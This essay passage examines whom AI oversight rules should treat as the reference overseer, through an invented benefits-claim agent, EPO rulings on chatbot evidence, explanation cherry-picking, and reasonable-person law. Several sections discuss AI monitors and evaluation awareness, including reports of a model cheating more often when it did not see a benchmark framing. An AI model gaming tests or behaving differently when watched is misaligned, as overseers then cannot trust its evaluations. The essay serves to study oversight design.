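The EPO's appeal boards have rejected a more casual use of chatbots. Case T 1193/23 concerned a patent for safely starting and stopping a rotor in a spinning machine. One party cited ChatGPT's answers as evidence of how a skilled reader would understand the patent's wording. The board replied that the growing use of chatbots doesn't justify assuming that an answer reflects a skilled person's understanding at the relevant time, according to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025). Users don't know what data the model was trained on, and its answer can change with the context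 and wording of the question.

The board in T 206/22 also dismissed ChatGPT's answers, according to GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, a law firm's summary of both cases. The summary adds that a chatbot may draw on documents published after the relevant date and isn't equivalent to a specialist in a well-defined field. Kangxin's *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art* reports that the board in T 1193/23 suggested technical literature as better evidence. That board also had little ChatGPT evidence to assess, because the party hadn't filed the full prompts and answers, according to Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person*.

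Several of these flaws have practical remedies. Gierse and colleagues note that an archived model can't contain later documents, and a party can file the whole exchange. The unknown training data is harder to remedy, but an office could at least test the model on cases with known answers.

Even with better records, the boards' basic reason would still hold. The legal test is what a human specialist would understand, and the chatbot's answer was only indirect evidence of that. If a rule on AI oversight made a monitor the reference overseer, the monitor's answers wouldn't have to resemble a human's, so the boards' decisions don't count against such a rule. But they show that a drafter has to choose between a human standard and a machine standard, because evidence suited to one may be useless for the other.

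### When no unaided person can follow the system

If the standard allows whatever tools are available, a developer can pass with a system that nobody could follow without them. If agents then become harder to read as monitors get better at reading them, both could pass every year while the people responsible for them understand less and less.

A supporter of AI-equipped oversight can reply that people have long relied on instruments. Radiologists can't see a fracture without an X-ray machine, and few auditors could check a large company's accounts without a computer. No one would oversee an AI system without tools, so it is strange to judge the system by whether an unaided reader could understand it. This argument seems right, but limited.

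But a radiologist still has to read the image an X-ray machine produces, whereas a monitor that reports no problems in 40,000 claims has examined the claims itself. The office then has to trust the monitor, whose reasoning may be no easier to check than the agent's. If the monitor is a language model similar to the agent, it may make the same mistake and treat a month's income as the total paid on that month's paydays.

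How much the caseworker has to trust the monitor depends on whether it has raised an alarm. Suppose it reports that the agent counted five weekly payments on the cleaner's claim when it should have counted four under the office's rule, and lists the dates. She can confirm the error in a minute without trusting the monitor, even if she would never have found it herself in 24 million words. If the monitor reports nothing, she has nothing to check and has to trust that it didn't miss an error.

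The office can check the claims that the monitor didn't flag by sampling them. If caseworkers review 300 chosen at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged claims are wrong. That is reassuring, but with nearly 40,000 unflagged claims, there could still be almost 400 mistakes. The sample could easily miss a fault that affected a few dozen people.

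A reasonable compromise would let AI do the searching but require that a named person be able to check what it finds. The benefits agent could meet that requirement because its mistakes involve dates, sums and rules, which a person can check. The requirement would be much harder to apply to an agent whose work only another AI, the monitor, could evaluate. Calling such an agent "understandable" would no longer imply that any person understood its work.

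### A fixed monitor or a moving one

A rule that names an AI monitor also has to specify the version. The invented scores below are for two versions of the benefits agent, each tested with a January 2026 monitor and a January 2027 monitor.

| | 2026 monitor | 2027 monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 agent | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2027 agent | 0.55 | 0.78 |

If the provider tests each agent with the monitor from the same year, it can report an improvement from 0.70 to 0.78. But all of the apparent gain came from the newer monitor, because the newer agent was harder to read with either monitor.

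A fixed, dated monitor avoids this problem. It also lets a developer test a system before selling it and know that the standard will not change the following month, much as the filing date fixes the standard in patent law. But someone has to keep the old monitor running. That is fairly easy if anyone can download the model, but a company may withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. Haque, Rose and DeSetto, whom Ni cites, suggest that the US patent office could maintain its own models, indexed by month, year or even day. An AI regulator could do the same.

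However, a fixed monitor gets out of date. Like the monitor that couldn't read French, a monitor from 2026 might, by 2029, fail an agent that every office could easily oversee with current tools. It might also miss kinds of mistake that newer agents make. For day-to-day oversight, an office has little reason to use anything but the best monitor it can afford, since a claimant whose payment is on hold doesn't benefit from comparability.

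For certification, a regulator could use the same monitor for a set period, perhaps two years, and announce its replacement in advance. Before switching, it should run both monitors on the same agents. If the agent that scored 0.55 with the old monitor scores 0.78 with the new one, the regulator would have to decide whether to raise the pass mark from 0.70. If it didn't, the agent would go from failing to passing even though neither the agent nor its caseworkers' understanding had changed.

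## The case for testing behaviour instead of understanding

A regulator could avoid choosing a monitor, or any other reader, by testing what the benefits agent does. On this view, claimants need the agent to hold the right claims and the office to have good reasons for each hold. Whether anyone understands how the agent works matters much less. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

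People who take this position also distrust the feeling of understanding, since an explanation can produce it even when the model is useless. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a model to diagnose breast cancer from measurements of cell nuclei, and it was right 96% of the time. They then trained the same kind of model on random labels, which gave it nothing to learn, and it was right 36% of the time. They explained both models with SHAP, which scores each input's contribution, and the explanations were hard to tell apart. Counting correct answers showed which model worked, but someone who read only the explanations could have felt equally well informed about either.

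### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues base their main argument on conflicting interests. An engineer explaining a model to a colleague wants the colleague to find the bug, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue would rather give an explanation that is hard to contest. They call the bank's situation adversarial and point out that legal debates about explanation mostly concern situations like it.

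This matters more because, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation. Their argument concerns *post-hoc* methods, which explain a decision after the model has made it and which measure different things. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the people it compares the customer with and, to some extent, the model itself. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the explanations could differ a lot even when the models agreed about a patient. A bank can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without saying anything false.

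An outside examiner could check the bank's explanation only by submitting cases to the model and seeing what it decides. With that access, she no longer needs the explanation. If she suspects discrimination, she can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's gender. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to run this kind of test and ignore what the bank says about its model.

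Later work has mostly strengthened the argument. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied whether an auditor could catch a provider who picks convenient explanations. In one experiment, the provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming only to prefer explanations with few changes. The auditor had the full stated procedure. The first ten explanations were all consistent with it, and only a check of 100 found eight that were not. Even an auditor who can reproduce every explanation can't tell how many others the provider discarded. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including any random starting numbers.

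A team that includes two of the 2022 authors has also worked out when an explanation tells its reader anything new. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with the set *F* of models that the bank might be using. Let *f* be the one it does use, *x₀* the applicant, and *E* the explanation method. The bank's decision narrows the possibilities to one set, and its explanation narrows them further:

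F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

The explanation is informative if the models in the smaller set can produce fewer patterns of decisions on a random sample of other applicants than the models in *F* can. If *F* contains decision trees of any depth, a SHAP explanation rules out no patterns. It rules some out if the applicant knows that the tree has only a few levels. Counterfactual explanations likewise become informative only when the model's score can't change too sharply between similar people. This result also supports people who want AI systems to be understandable, because a regulator could respond by requiring simpler models.

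Some evidence points the other way, though it's fairly weak. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts reviewed explanations of a bank's automated decisions and found them incomplete and hard to understand, but didn't think they created a conflict of interest between bank and customer. However, someone who sees one explanation can't know which others the bank could have sent. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends post-hoc explanations for medicine, where the developer and the doctor usually want the same thing. Bordt and colleagues would partly agree, since they accept that such explanations can help people who share a goal.

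Their argument is also limited to explanations of complicated models, rather than understanding in general, and they expect much of it not to apply to models simple enough to follow directly. The five-payday rule is the rule the agent used when it held the cleaner's claim, not one of a hundred equally good accounts of why it did so. An auditor who found the rule would have learned something the office couldn't replace with a more flattering explanation.

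### Reasons instead of mechanisms

A decision can be acceptable even if nobody can describe how the decision-maker reached it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares AI credit scoring with the work of a judge. Moods and prejudices may affect a judge, but nobody expects a judgment to list which of the judge's neurons fired. It has to state the facts and the law and argue from them to the result. A judge who relied on an expert can't just say that the expert decided.

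Górski wants banks to meet a similar standard, called *justifiable* AI. A rejected customer should receive the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument from these to the refusal. Neither the model's formulas and weights nor a statement that the bank used AI helps her. Górski reads the right to an explanation in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive as already including such a justification. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Henin and Le Métayer had already argued that explanations and justifications differ in kind, and later writers developed the point that an explanation describes how someone made a decision, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it.

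This standard would have worked well for the cleaner. To justify the hold, the office would have had to cite its rule that four weeks' pay counts as a month. Her declaration was correct under that rule, so the office could have discovered that it couldn't justify the hold without knowing how the agent adds up paydays.

But the office could instead have written that her employer paid her €1,390 in May, that she declared €1,112, and that claimants must declare their income in full. That justification also has facts, a rule and an argument, and it is wrong only because it leaves out the four-week rule. Somebody who knows that rule has to read the justification and reject it. Górski accepts that supervisory bodies as well as customers should be able to examine the argument. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that a person contesting a decision also needs access to evidence, a forum to hear the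 dispute, clear standards and an effective remedy.

Automation makes the reader's job harder. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but warns that they can produce convincing but false text. An office that has to justify thousands of holds a month would be very tempted to use such a tool.

A good justification may also have little to do with the real cause of a decision. In an invented example from Hinns and colleagues, Bob rejects Alice's loan application and tells her she would have succeeded with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have succeeded if she had been a man. Bob could still justify the refusal by citing her income. Only a comparison with how the model treats men would expose the problem, so a rule that requires justifications should also require tests of behaviour.

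### Situations outside the test

People who want understanding usually reply that a test covers only the situations in it. A tester who ran the benefits agent on every claim from April would miss the pay-cycle fault, just as the outside auditor's sample did. Someone who had read the agent's comparison rule could have predicted the failure in May without running any claims.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make tests cover more of what happens in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. For misbehaviours whose frequency then changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13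 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, at about 35 cases per 100,000 replies instead of fewer than 2. Williams and colleagues think this happened mainly because their simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough.

The benefits office could do something similar by running each new version of its agent on the previous year's claims. This would be a much better test than April alone, because a full year would include several months with five paydays. The test would not cover a benefit rule that changes next January.

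Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge which transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was roughly how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Of each company's models, the newest scored highest. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is checking, or worse because its actions have no real consequences.

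It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. A tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. An earlier version's behaviour barely changed. The two findings may be compatible, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

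Even someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has a reason to want some understanding, because it can help them decide whether to trust a test. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might notice that the agent suspects a test, though models don't always write such suspicions down. Researchers can also look inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. The post reasonably complains that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

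### Error rates at the benefits office

The agent's ability to recognise a test probably wouldn't affect the pay-cycle fault, because it adds up paydays the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Suppose half of the office's 40,000 monthly claims come from women and half from men. Of the claimants, 3,000 are paid weekly, including 2,000 women, and the rest are paid monthly. In April the agent holds 2.5% of claims in every group. In May it holds every weekly-paid claim and still holds 2.5% of the monthly-paid claims in each group.

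| Group | Claims | Held in April | Held in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40,000 | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Women | 20,000 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| Men | 20,000 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Paid monthly | 37,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Paid weekly | 3,000 | 2.5% | 100% |

The last row would be enough to stop the agent without anyone having to read its logs or code, which is a strength of the position.

But a tester who grouped claims only by sex, as an equality audit might, would find that the agent holds women's claims more often and could spend weeks looking for a bias against women. The finding would be correct, since the fault harms more women than men, but it would lead to the wrong repair. If the office adjusted the agent until the two rates matched, the agent might hold more men's claims and still hold the claims of everyone paid weekly.

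The table also gives hold rates rather than error rates. To calculate error rates, the tester has to decide which holds were wrong. If the tester treats the payroll total for May as a claimant's true income, all the weekly-paid claimants under-declared, so every hold on them was correct and the group's error rate is zero. If the tester applies the four-week rule, nearly all of those holds were mistakes. The tester therefore needs to know the rule, just as the caseworker and the auditor did.

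Group rates are least useful to a person whose problem is unusual. Suppose an employer records a colleague's overtime under one claimant's name, and the agent holds her claim. She is one case in 40,000, so a table of group rates wouldn't reveal the error. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse a single decision: incorrect data about the person, relevant facts that the decision ignored, and equally well-supported models that disagree about the case. To show that her data is incorrect, she would need to see the payroll entry. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the common explanation methods wouldn't give her adequate grounds to contest the decision, because at best they show that the model is wrong about somebody similar. Her case counts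 against relying on group tests, but it doesn't show that she needs to understand the model.

### Who reads the test report

Somebody still has to choose the groups, decide what counts as an error and say how many errors are acceptable. When behaviour is tested, the reference overseers are therefore the people who design the test and read its results, rather than the person who reads the system. A manager who saw only the top row of the table might conclude that more people had cheated in May. METR's review of Anthropic showed that a reader's judgement can also depend on which evidence the developer leaves out.

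Testing behaviour is still worthwhile for a system like the benefits agent. It is much easier to find someone who knows the benefit rules and can compare percentages than someone who can follow the agent's reasoning, and the office can describe quite precisely what the tester must know and do. The advantage shrinks when it is hard to tell whether an output is right. If an agent wrote long legal opinions, for example, the person marking the test would need to be a good lawyer with plenty of time, and a regulator would again have to decide how skilled that lawyer must be.

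## Should the reference overseer be average or ideal?

A regulator that picks a caseworker as the reader, or a lawyer to mark an agent's legal opinions, still has to decide how good that person should be. Suppose the benefits office allows ten minutes for each held claim, but its software shows that caseworkers spend four on average. An ideal caseworker, who checked every figure against the payroll record and the rules, would take twenty. (These figures are invented, like the others about the office.) A law requiring the agent to be understandable to "a reasonable caseworker" could mean the average caseworker, the ideal one, or someone in between.

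Lawyers have long argued over the same ambiguity in the reasonable person. A reference person can represent people as they are, as they should be, or some mix of the two. Patent courts haven't settled the question for the skilled person either, as Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen complained.

### Average, ideal, efficient or mixed

On the descriptive account, reasonable conduct is average conduct. Lawyers often credit this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct". Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, doubts that Holmes meant a strict average, since he was writing about prudent people. Ordinary language supports the account. American judges usually tell juries to look for "ordinary care", and Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, asks why lawyers should then define the standard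 as something other than what is common. Most jurors also know more about how people around them behave than about moral theory.

The usual objection to an average standard is that careless people would set it wherever they were the majority. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat without a reliable radio lost its cargo in a storm, and its operator argued that common practice should decide whether it needed one. Judge Learned Hand replied that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

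Miller and Perry (2012), whom Jaeger quotes, go further and call a purely descriptive definition "a logical impossibility". They conclude that the standard has to start from a moral principle. In their view, jurors can't identify the reasonable person from familiarity with their society, even if they think they can.

Averaging caseworkers' habits can give a misleading picture of what most of them would catch. Suppose 60% of caseworkers open the payroll record and 60% look up the rule on pay periods, but only 20% do both, and finding the fifth payday requires both. An "average caseworker" assembled one habit at a time would find the error, because most caseworkers have each habit, but four in five real caseworkers would miss it.

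Prescriptive accounts start from what people ought to do. Some look to a community's ideals, which may be quite different from its habits. Keating defines reasonable care as the level that "fairly reconciles the conflicting liberties of injurers and victims". In a 2014 case, Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court considered the English version of the reasonable person, an imaginary London commuter called "the man on the Clapham omnibus". He said that evidence from actual passengers about what they would have done was "beside the point", because the court applies a legal standard. If a rule on AI oversight took that line, nobody could challenge the agent's screen by trying it on real caseworkers, which would be strange for a rule about whether people can understand something.

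The most influential prescriptive account among legal scholars is economic. In a 1947 case, Judge Hand put negligence into algebra. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it, and *L* the loss if the injury happens. Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if

B < PL.

At €30 an hour, the 16 extra minutes that the ideal caseworker spends compared with the average one cost €8. Suppose a wrongful hold costs a claimant €300 in late fees and borrowing, and the extra time would always catch it. In a normal month, 2% of holds are wrongful, so the expected loss is 0.02 × €300 = €6. That is less than €8, so the caseworker can reasonably stop after 4 minutes. In May, about three holds in four are wrongful, so the expected loss is about €225 and she should take the full 20 minutes. But she could do this calculation correctly only if she already knew about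 the fault, which the extra time was meant to help her discover.

On hybrid accounts, the standard depends on both what people do and what they should do. Zipursky defended a brief version in 2015, and Tobia developed it. One of Tobia's examples is the rule that reasonable provocation can reduce murder to manslaughter. An ideal person would never kill because someone provoked them, so the rule makes sense only given how ordinary people react. But a court wouldn't excuse a reaction just because it was common.

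Tobia describes three ways to combine the average and the ideal but doesn't choose among them. A court could start from the ideal and relax it towards what people manage, start from the average and correct it where it is plainly bad, or treat both as evidence in every case. The choice among these approaches matters for an overseer.

### How lay people apply the word

Tobia also tested the hybrid account in three online experiments with 48, 59 and 217 participants. In the first, participants gave a "reasonable" quantity for each of 20 everyday things, such as hours of television a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals that participants in an earlier study had given. The reasonable quantity fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 things, and for 18 when participants in the second experiment imagined that they were jurors.

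In the third experiment, separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable and "legally reasonable" amounts for 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes. For 11 of the 13, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, with or without the legal framing. For the wait before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and just under 10 for the legally reasonable. Participants also thought that patients on average want to hear 59% of the available medical details, that 75% would be ideal, and that 68% was legally reasonable.

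The pattern is fairly consistent, but it is weaker in places than the totals suggest. In the third experiment, without the legal framing, the judged average did not significantly help to predict the reasonable amount once the ideal was in the model. Some answers also fell outside the range between the average and the ideal. Asked what share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, people gave 13% as the average, 22% as the ideal and 32% as reasonable. Even when the group mean falls between the average and the ideal, it doesn't show that any individual blends the two, because the mean would also fall there if half the participants answered with the average and half with the ideal.

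Jaeger gave participants facts to use instead of asking for quantities. In the first of four experiments, 99 people each decided four invented negligence cases. In one, a haulage company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides, and a man suffered burns in a crash. Participants were told that either 10% or 90% of companies in that position would have bought the trucks. They were also told that the trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost an extra $25,000 or $75,000, so the precaution was worth its cost only at the lower price.

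Common practice made a large difference. Participants found the defendant negligent in 77% of cases when most others would have taken the precaution, and in 49% when few would have. Cost and benefit had no significant effect. In a second experiment with 111 people, Jaeger widened the gap between cost and benefit until one was nine times the other, and still found no detectable effect. Across both experiments, participants found negligence in 66.5% of cases where the precaution was worth its cost and 63.3% where it wasn't. This counts against the theory that juries unknowingly carry out Hand's calculation, though a null result can't show that costs never matter.

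Common practice didn't fully determine participants' judgments. In the first experiment, 42% found the defendant negligent even when custom and cost both favored it. Jaeger therefore argues only that the standard is *partly* empirical.

Two smaller experiments tested which empirical standard people use. Jaeger contrasts the average person with an "aspirational" one, at about the ninetieth percentile, who is more careful than most people but does only what some real people would do. In one experiment, 60 participants judged corporate defendants. Ten people's verdicts fitted the aspirational standard and five fitted the average. In the other, 53 participants judged individuals who had failed to see, hear or remember something. Eighteen people's verdicts fitted the average standard and four fitted the aspirational. In both experiments, most people fitted neither. Perhaps jurors expect more of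 a company making a considered decision than of a person who misses something. If so, they might judge the office that set the schedule more strictly than the caseworker who overlooked a payday.

Evidence from everyday language suggests a different answer. In *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) relied on the tendency of adjectives joined by "and" to share a tone, as in "cruel and manipulative". They trained a classifier on 6,000 Reddit comments to separate three kinds of word: *evaluative* words, which praise or condemn by their meaning ("cruel"), *value-associated* words, which tend to have good or bad associations ("rainy"), and *descriptive* words ("wooden"). The classifier labelled "reasonable" evaluative in 53% of uses, value-associated in 30% and descriptive in 17%. It labelled "ordinary", which judges use to explain "reasonable" to juries, descriptive in 84%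 of uses.

Baumgartner and Kneer conclude that the prescriptive account fits lay usage better than the hybrid one. This depends on their doubtful assumption that a hybrid word would be value-associated. "Generous" is one of their own examples of an evaluative word, yet how large a tip counts as generous depends on what people usually leave. So a word can always express approval even if common practice helps determine when it applies.

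The classifier's 91% accuracy may also overstate its reliability, because it was tested on new comments about the same adjectives it had trained on. It labelled "unreasonable" value-associated 79% of the time, although the researchers had expected the word to behave like "reasonable".

Tobia and sixteen co-authors, including Kneer, returned to the question in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025). *How to make a reasonable person*, by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, cites that study and Tobia's earlier one as support for a hybrid of the average and the ideal, and notes that Baumgartner and Kneer disagree.

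Wu and colleagues focused on how jurors form their idea of the reasonable person. They wrote 11 stories in which somebody causes harm, including one about a woman who shoots her abusive husband during an attack. For each defendant they listed 15 features: five demographic facts, five traits or preferences, and five actions. One group of 150 people rated the features for relevance, normality and how much control the defendant had over them. The researchers split another 200 people into four groups. One of these groups picked the features that a reasonable person in the same situation would share with the defendant, and another picked the features that such a person would lack.

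The participants mostly kept the defendant and changed the defendant's actions. They carried over 59% of the features and marked only 6% as different, and 95% of the features marked as different were actions. They were most likely to keep normal features and least likely to keep abnormal ones that the defendant could control.

A tribunal that defined a reasonable caseworker in this way would probably start with the woman who handled the cleaner's claim. It would take her 4-minute pace as given, since that pace is normal in her office and largely outside her control, and ask whether she should have opened the payroll record. That seems fair to the caseworker, but it would be a poor way to judge the office, because the standard would include the working conditions that caused the mistake.

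### From how jurors judge to how overseers should be

These experiments suggest that if drafters leave "reasonable" undefined in a law, lay decision-makers will give a lot of weight to common practice, probably adjust it slightly towards an ideal, and largely ignore calculations of cost. The participants were American residents responding to short online scenarios, so real juries may differ, but a developer could still plan around these tendencies.

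How capable an overseer *ought* to be is a separate question that no survey of usage can answer. Jaeger acknowledges this gap between "is" and "ought" and tries to bridge it with an argument about juries. American law leaves reasonableness mostly to juries so that a community can set its own expectations of conduct, and judges who applied a different concept would undermine that arrangement. The argument is decent for juries but much weaker for AI audits, where an inspector would usually decide and the public has hardly any shared habits of overseeing agents for a jury to draw on.

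The experiments also covered how carefully people should act, or how much of something they should do or have, but not how much a reasonable reader should be able to work out from a screen.

### What the screen must show in 4 minutes and in 20

Assuming a more capable caseworker makes the standard easier for the developer to meet, just as assuming a fairly clever claimant would have made it easier for the office. Suppose the agent's screen shows the declared income, the employer's figure and a link to the payroll record. With this screen, caseworkers with 20 minutes find 93 of 100 wrongful holds, and caseworkers with 4 minutes find 30. If the pass mark is 90, the screen passes when tested with the ideal caseworker, who has 20 minutes, but fails badly with the average one, who has 4.

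The table shows roughly what the developer would have to provide under four calibrations. It assumes that a caseworker at the ninetieth percentile spends 7 minutes on a file. The figure for the blend is based on Tobia's second experiment, in which the average and the ideal had almost equal weight when the answers were analysed on a logarithmic scale. Equal weights on that scale give the geometric mean, √(4 × 20), or about 9 minutes. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has asked jurors about caseworkers.

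| Calibration | Time per file | What the system must show | What it can leave to the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 minutes | All five payments with their dates, the four-week rule beside them, and a note that the gap equals one week's pay | Deciding whether the hold is right |
| Ninetieth percentile | 7 minutes | The five payments with their dates, and the rule | Noticing that the gap is one week's pay |
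| Blend | 9 minutes | The five payments with their dates | Remembering the rule and applying it |
| Ideal | 20 minutes | The two totals, a link to the payroll record, and a manual that states how the agent adds up income | Finding the payments, counting them and comparing the agent's method with the rule |

The blend suits a courtroom better than it suits design. A jury that settles on 9 minutes is judging past conduct, and a compromise between two defensible answers may be the fairest result. But a developer who designs for a 9-minute reader has designed for someone who hardly exists in this office, where even the slower caseworkers take about 7 minutes, so most of the staff would still miss the fifth payday.

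### Whether an average standard approves bad practice

The objection from *The T.J. Hooper* applies to the benefits office but not to the developer. Using an average reader as the standard doesn't excuse the developer, because the 4-minute screen is the most demanding in the table. But if 4 minutes counts as reasonable because every benefits office works at that pace, a manager has no reason to allow more, even though the whole profession may have lagged.

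The average can also fall. If the better screen lets people finish in 3 minutes, the office may shorten the schedule, and the next survey will record 3 minutes as normal. The developer then has to fit the same explanation into less time or cut part of it. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum time and keeping it when habits change.

Average *performance* would be a much worse benchmark than average time. Suppose caseworkers across the country now catch 55 of every 100 wrongful holds. A rule that treated the usual result as good enough would approve an agent whose overseers miss the other 45. We started with a real reader who has 4 minutes to find out whether that reader could do the job, so the job has to be defined by something other than how well such readers usually do.

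Nobody can spot some faults in 4 minutes, however good the screen is. For example, another worker's overtime may be recorded under a claimant's name. Under an average standard, the agent fails for those claims. That seems the right verdict until the office gives such claims more time or stops letting the agent hold them, although the developer could fairly complain that it is being blamed for the office's time limit.

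### Whether an ideal standard approves systems nobody can follow

The opposite objection is stronger. In a normal month the agent holds about 1,000 claims. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take a team of four, working seven hours a day, about 12 working days, which is a lot of work but possible. In May the agent holds about 3,900, which would take the same team more than 46 working days. Nobody can therefore work as the ideal caseworker would in the month when the office most needs her. If only she could understand the agent, it could be certified as understandable even though nobody could oversee it in practice.

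A defender of an ideal standard could reply that it is meant to make people improve. It can do that in negligence law, because the person who falls short pays for the harm. In AI oversight, the developer benefits from the high standard but the office's staff have to meet it, so the developer has no reason to care whether they do.

Jaeger's aspirational person avoids the worst of this, since somebody in the community has to be capable of the conduct. But a screen that works only for the most careful tenth of caseworkers fails the other nine-tenths. The ninetieth percentile is a strict standard for drivers, but applying it to readers lets a developer design for the best ones.

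### An unevenly ideal overseer

So far, the caseworker has been either entirely average or entirely ideal. Patent law combines the two in its skilled person, who knows all published work but has only ordinary creativity. No real engineer fits this description, but the standard works because each half has a purpose. Presuming complete knowledge stops people from patenting what the public already has, while presuming only ordinary creativity leaves room to reward people who are more creative.

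The reasonable person standard is uneven too. Jurors can expect ordinary care at any given moment, but the law makes no allowance for the lapses in attention that everybody eventually has. Jaeger quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which accepts that this makes the reasonable person "infallible in a way that ordinary people are not".

An overseer could also be uneven, but copying either profile would be a mistake. Suppose a regulator presumed that the caseworker had read everything the developer published. The developer could then disclose on page 212 of a manual that "month" means every payday in the calendar month, and the agent would count as understandable even if no caseworker had opened it.

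Assuming that attention never lapses would be just as bad, since lapses are among the main failures in repetitive checking. If a caseworker checks 40 files a day and has a 95% chance of being properly attentive on each one, independently of the others, her chance of getting through a day without a lapse is 0.95^40, or about one in eight.

A better approach is to idealise a trait only if somebody has a duty to supply it and an inspector can check that they have. Knowledge of the four-week rule easily passes this test, because the office can teach the rule and examine every caseworker on it. Time to review each claim also passes, though it takes more effort to supply and check. A regulator could prescribe ten minutes per claim, more than twice the current average, provided that an inspector could confirm from the office's logs that caseworkers got them. Nobody can supply unfailing attention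 to the fortieth near-identical file, so the regulator should assume that attention will lapse and require the developer to design for that.

This approach is closest to Tobia's corrected average, applied to each specification field separately. It starts from the people who do the work and departs from them only where the office can be made to close the gap. The pass mark is an exception, because caseworkers' current performance doesn't show how many wrongful holds are tolerable. That depends on what a wrongful hold does to someone whose rent is due, and a regulator has to decide it openly before anyone tests the screen.

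## Testing understanding with human readers

Once a regulator has decided how many wrongful holds a caseworker may miss, someone has to check whether she stays within that limit. The obvious way is a comprehension test. The tester recruits people who match the description of the reference overseer, gives them a task with the material, tools and time they would have at work, and compares the results with a pass mark chosen beforehand. The tester uses each field of the specification to set up the test. For example, "two years of casework, but no statistics" determines whom to recruit, and "ten minutes per claim" determines the time limit.

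Regulators of medicines and medical devices already rely on tests like this. The tests differ mainly in what a participant must do to pass, which can change the result a great deal.

### Finding and understanding a medicine leaflet

EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's box to reflect consultations with "target patient groups", a rule that has applied to new medicines since October 2005. The law doesn't prescribe a method, but the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes one. Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) republishes that guideline, and HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) shows that Croatia's regulator still tells companies to follow it.

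The company recruits people who can imagine needing the medicine. It leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include some people who find written information difficult. An interviewer sees each participant alone for up to 45 minutes, with a full-colour copy of the leaflet to hand, and usually asks 12 to 15 questions. The questions follow a different order from the leaflet and use different words, so participants can't answer by matching phrases. They have to find the information, put it in their own words and say what they would do. The company revises the leaflet until ten people do well enough, then tests the same version on ten more.

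To pass, 90% of participants should find each piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it. Multiplying the two gives

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

which the guideline turns into 16 correct answers out of 20. The leaflet has to reach 16 on every question, so a good result on dosage can't make up for a bad one on side effects. It is a coarse filter, though, since a question that only 70% of patients could answer would still pass about a quarter of the time.

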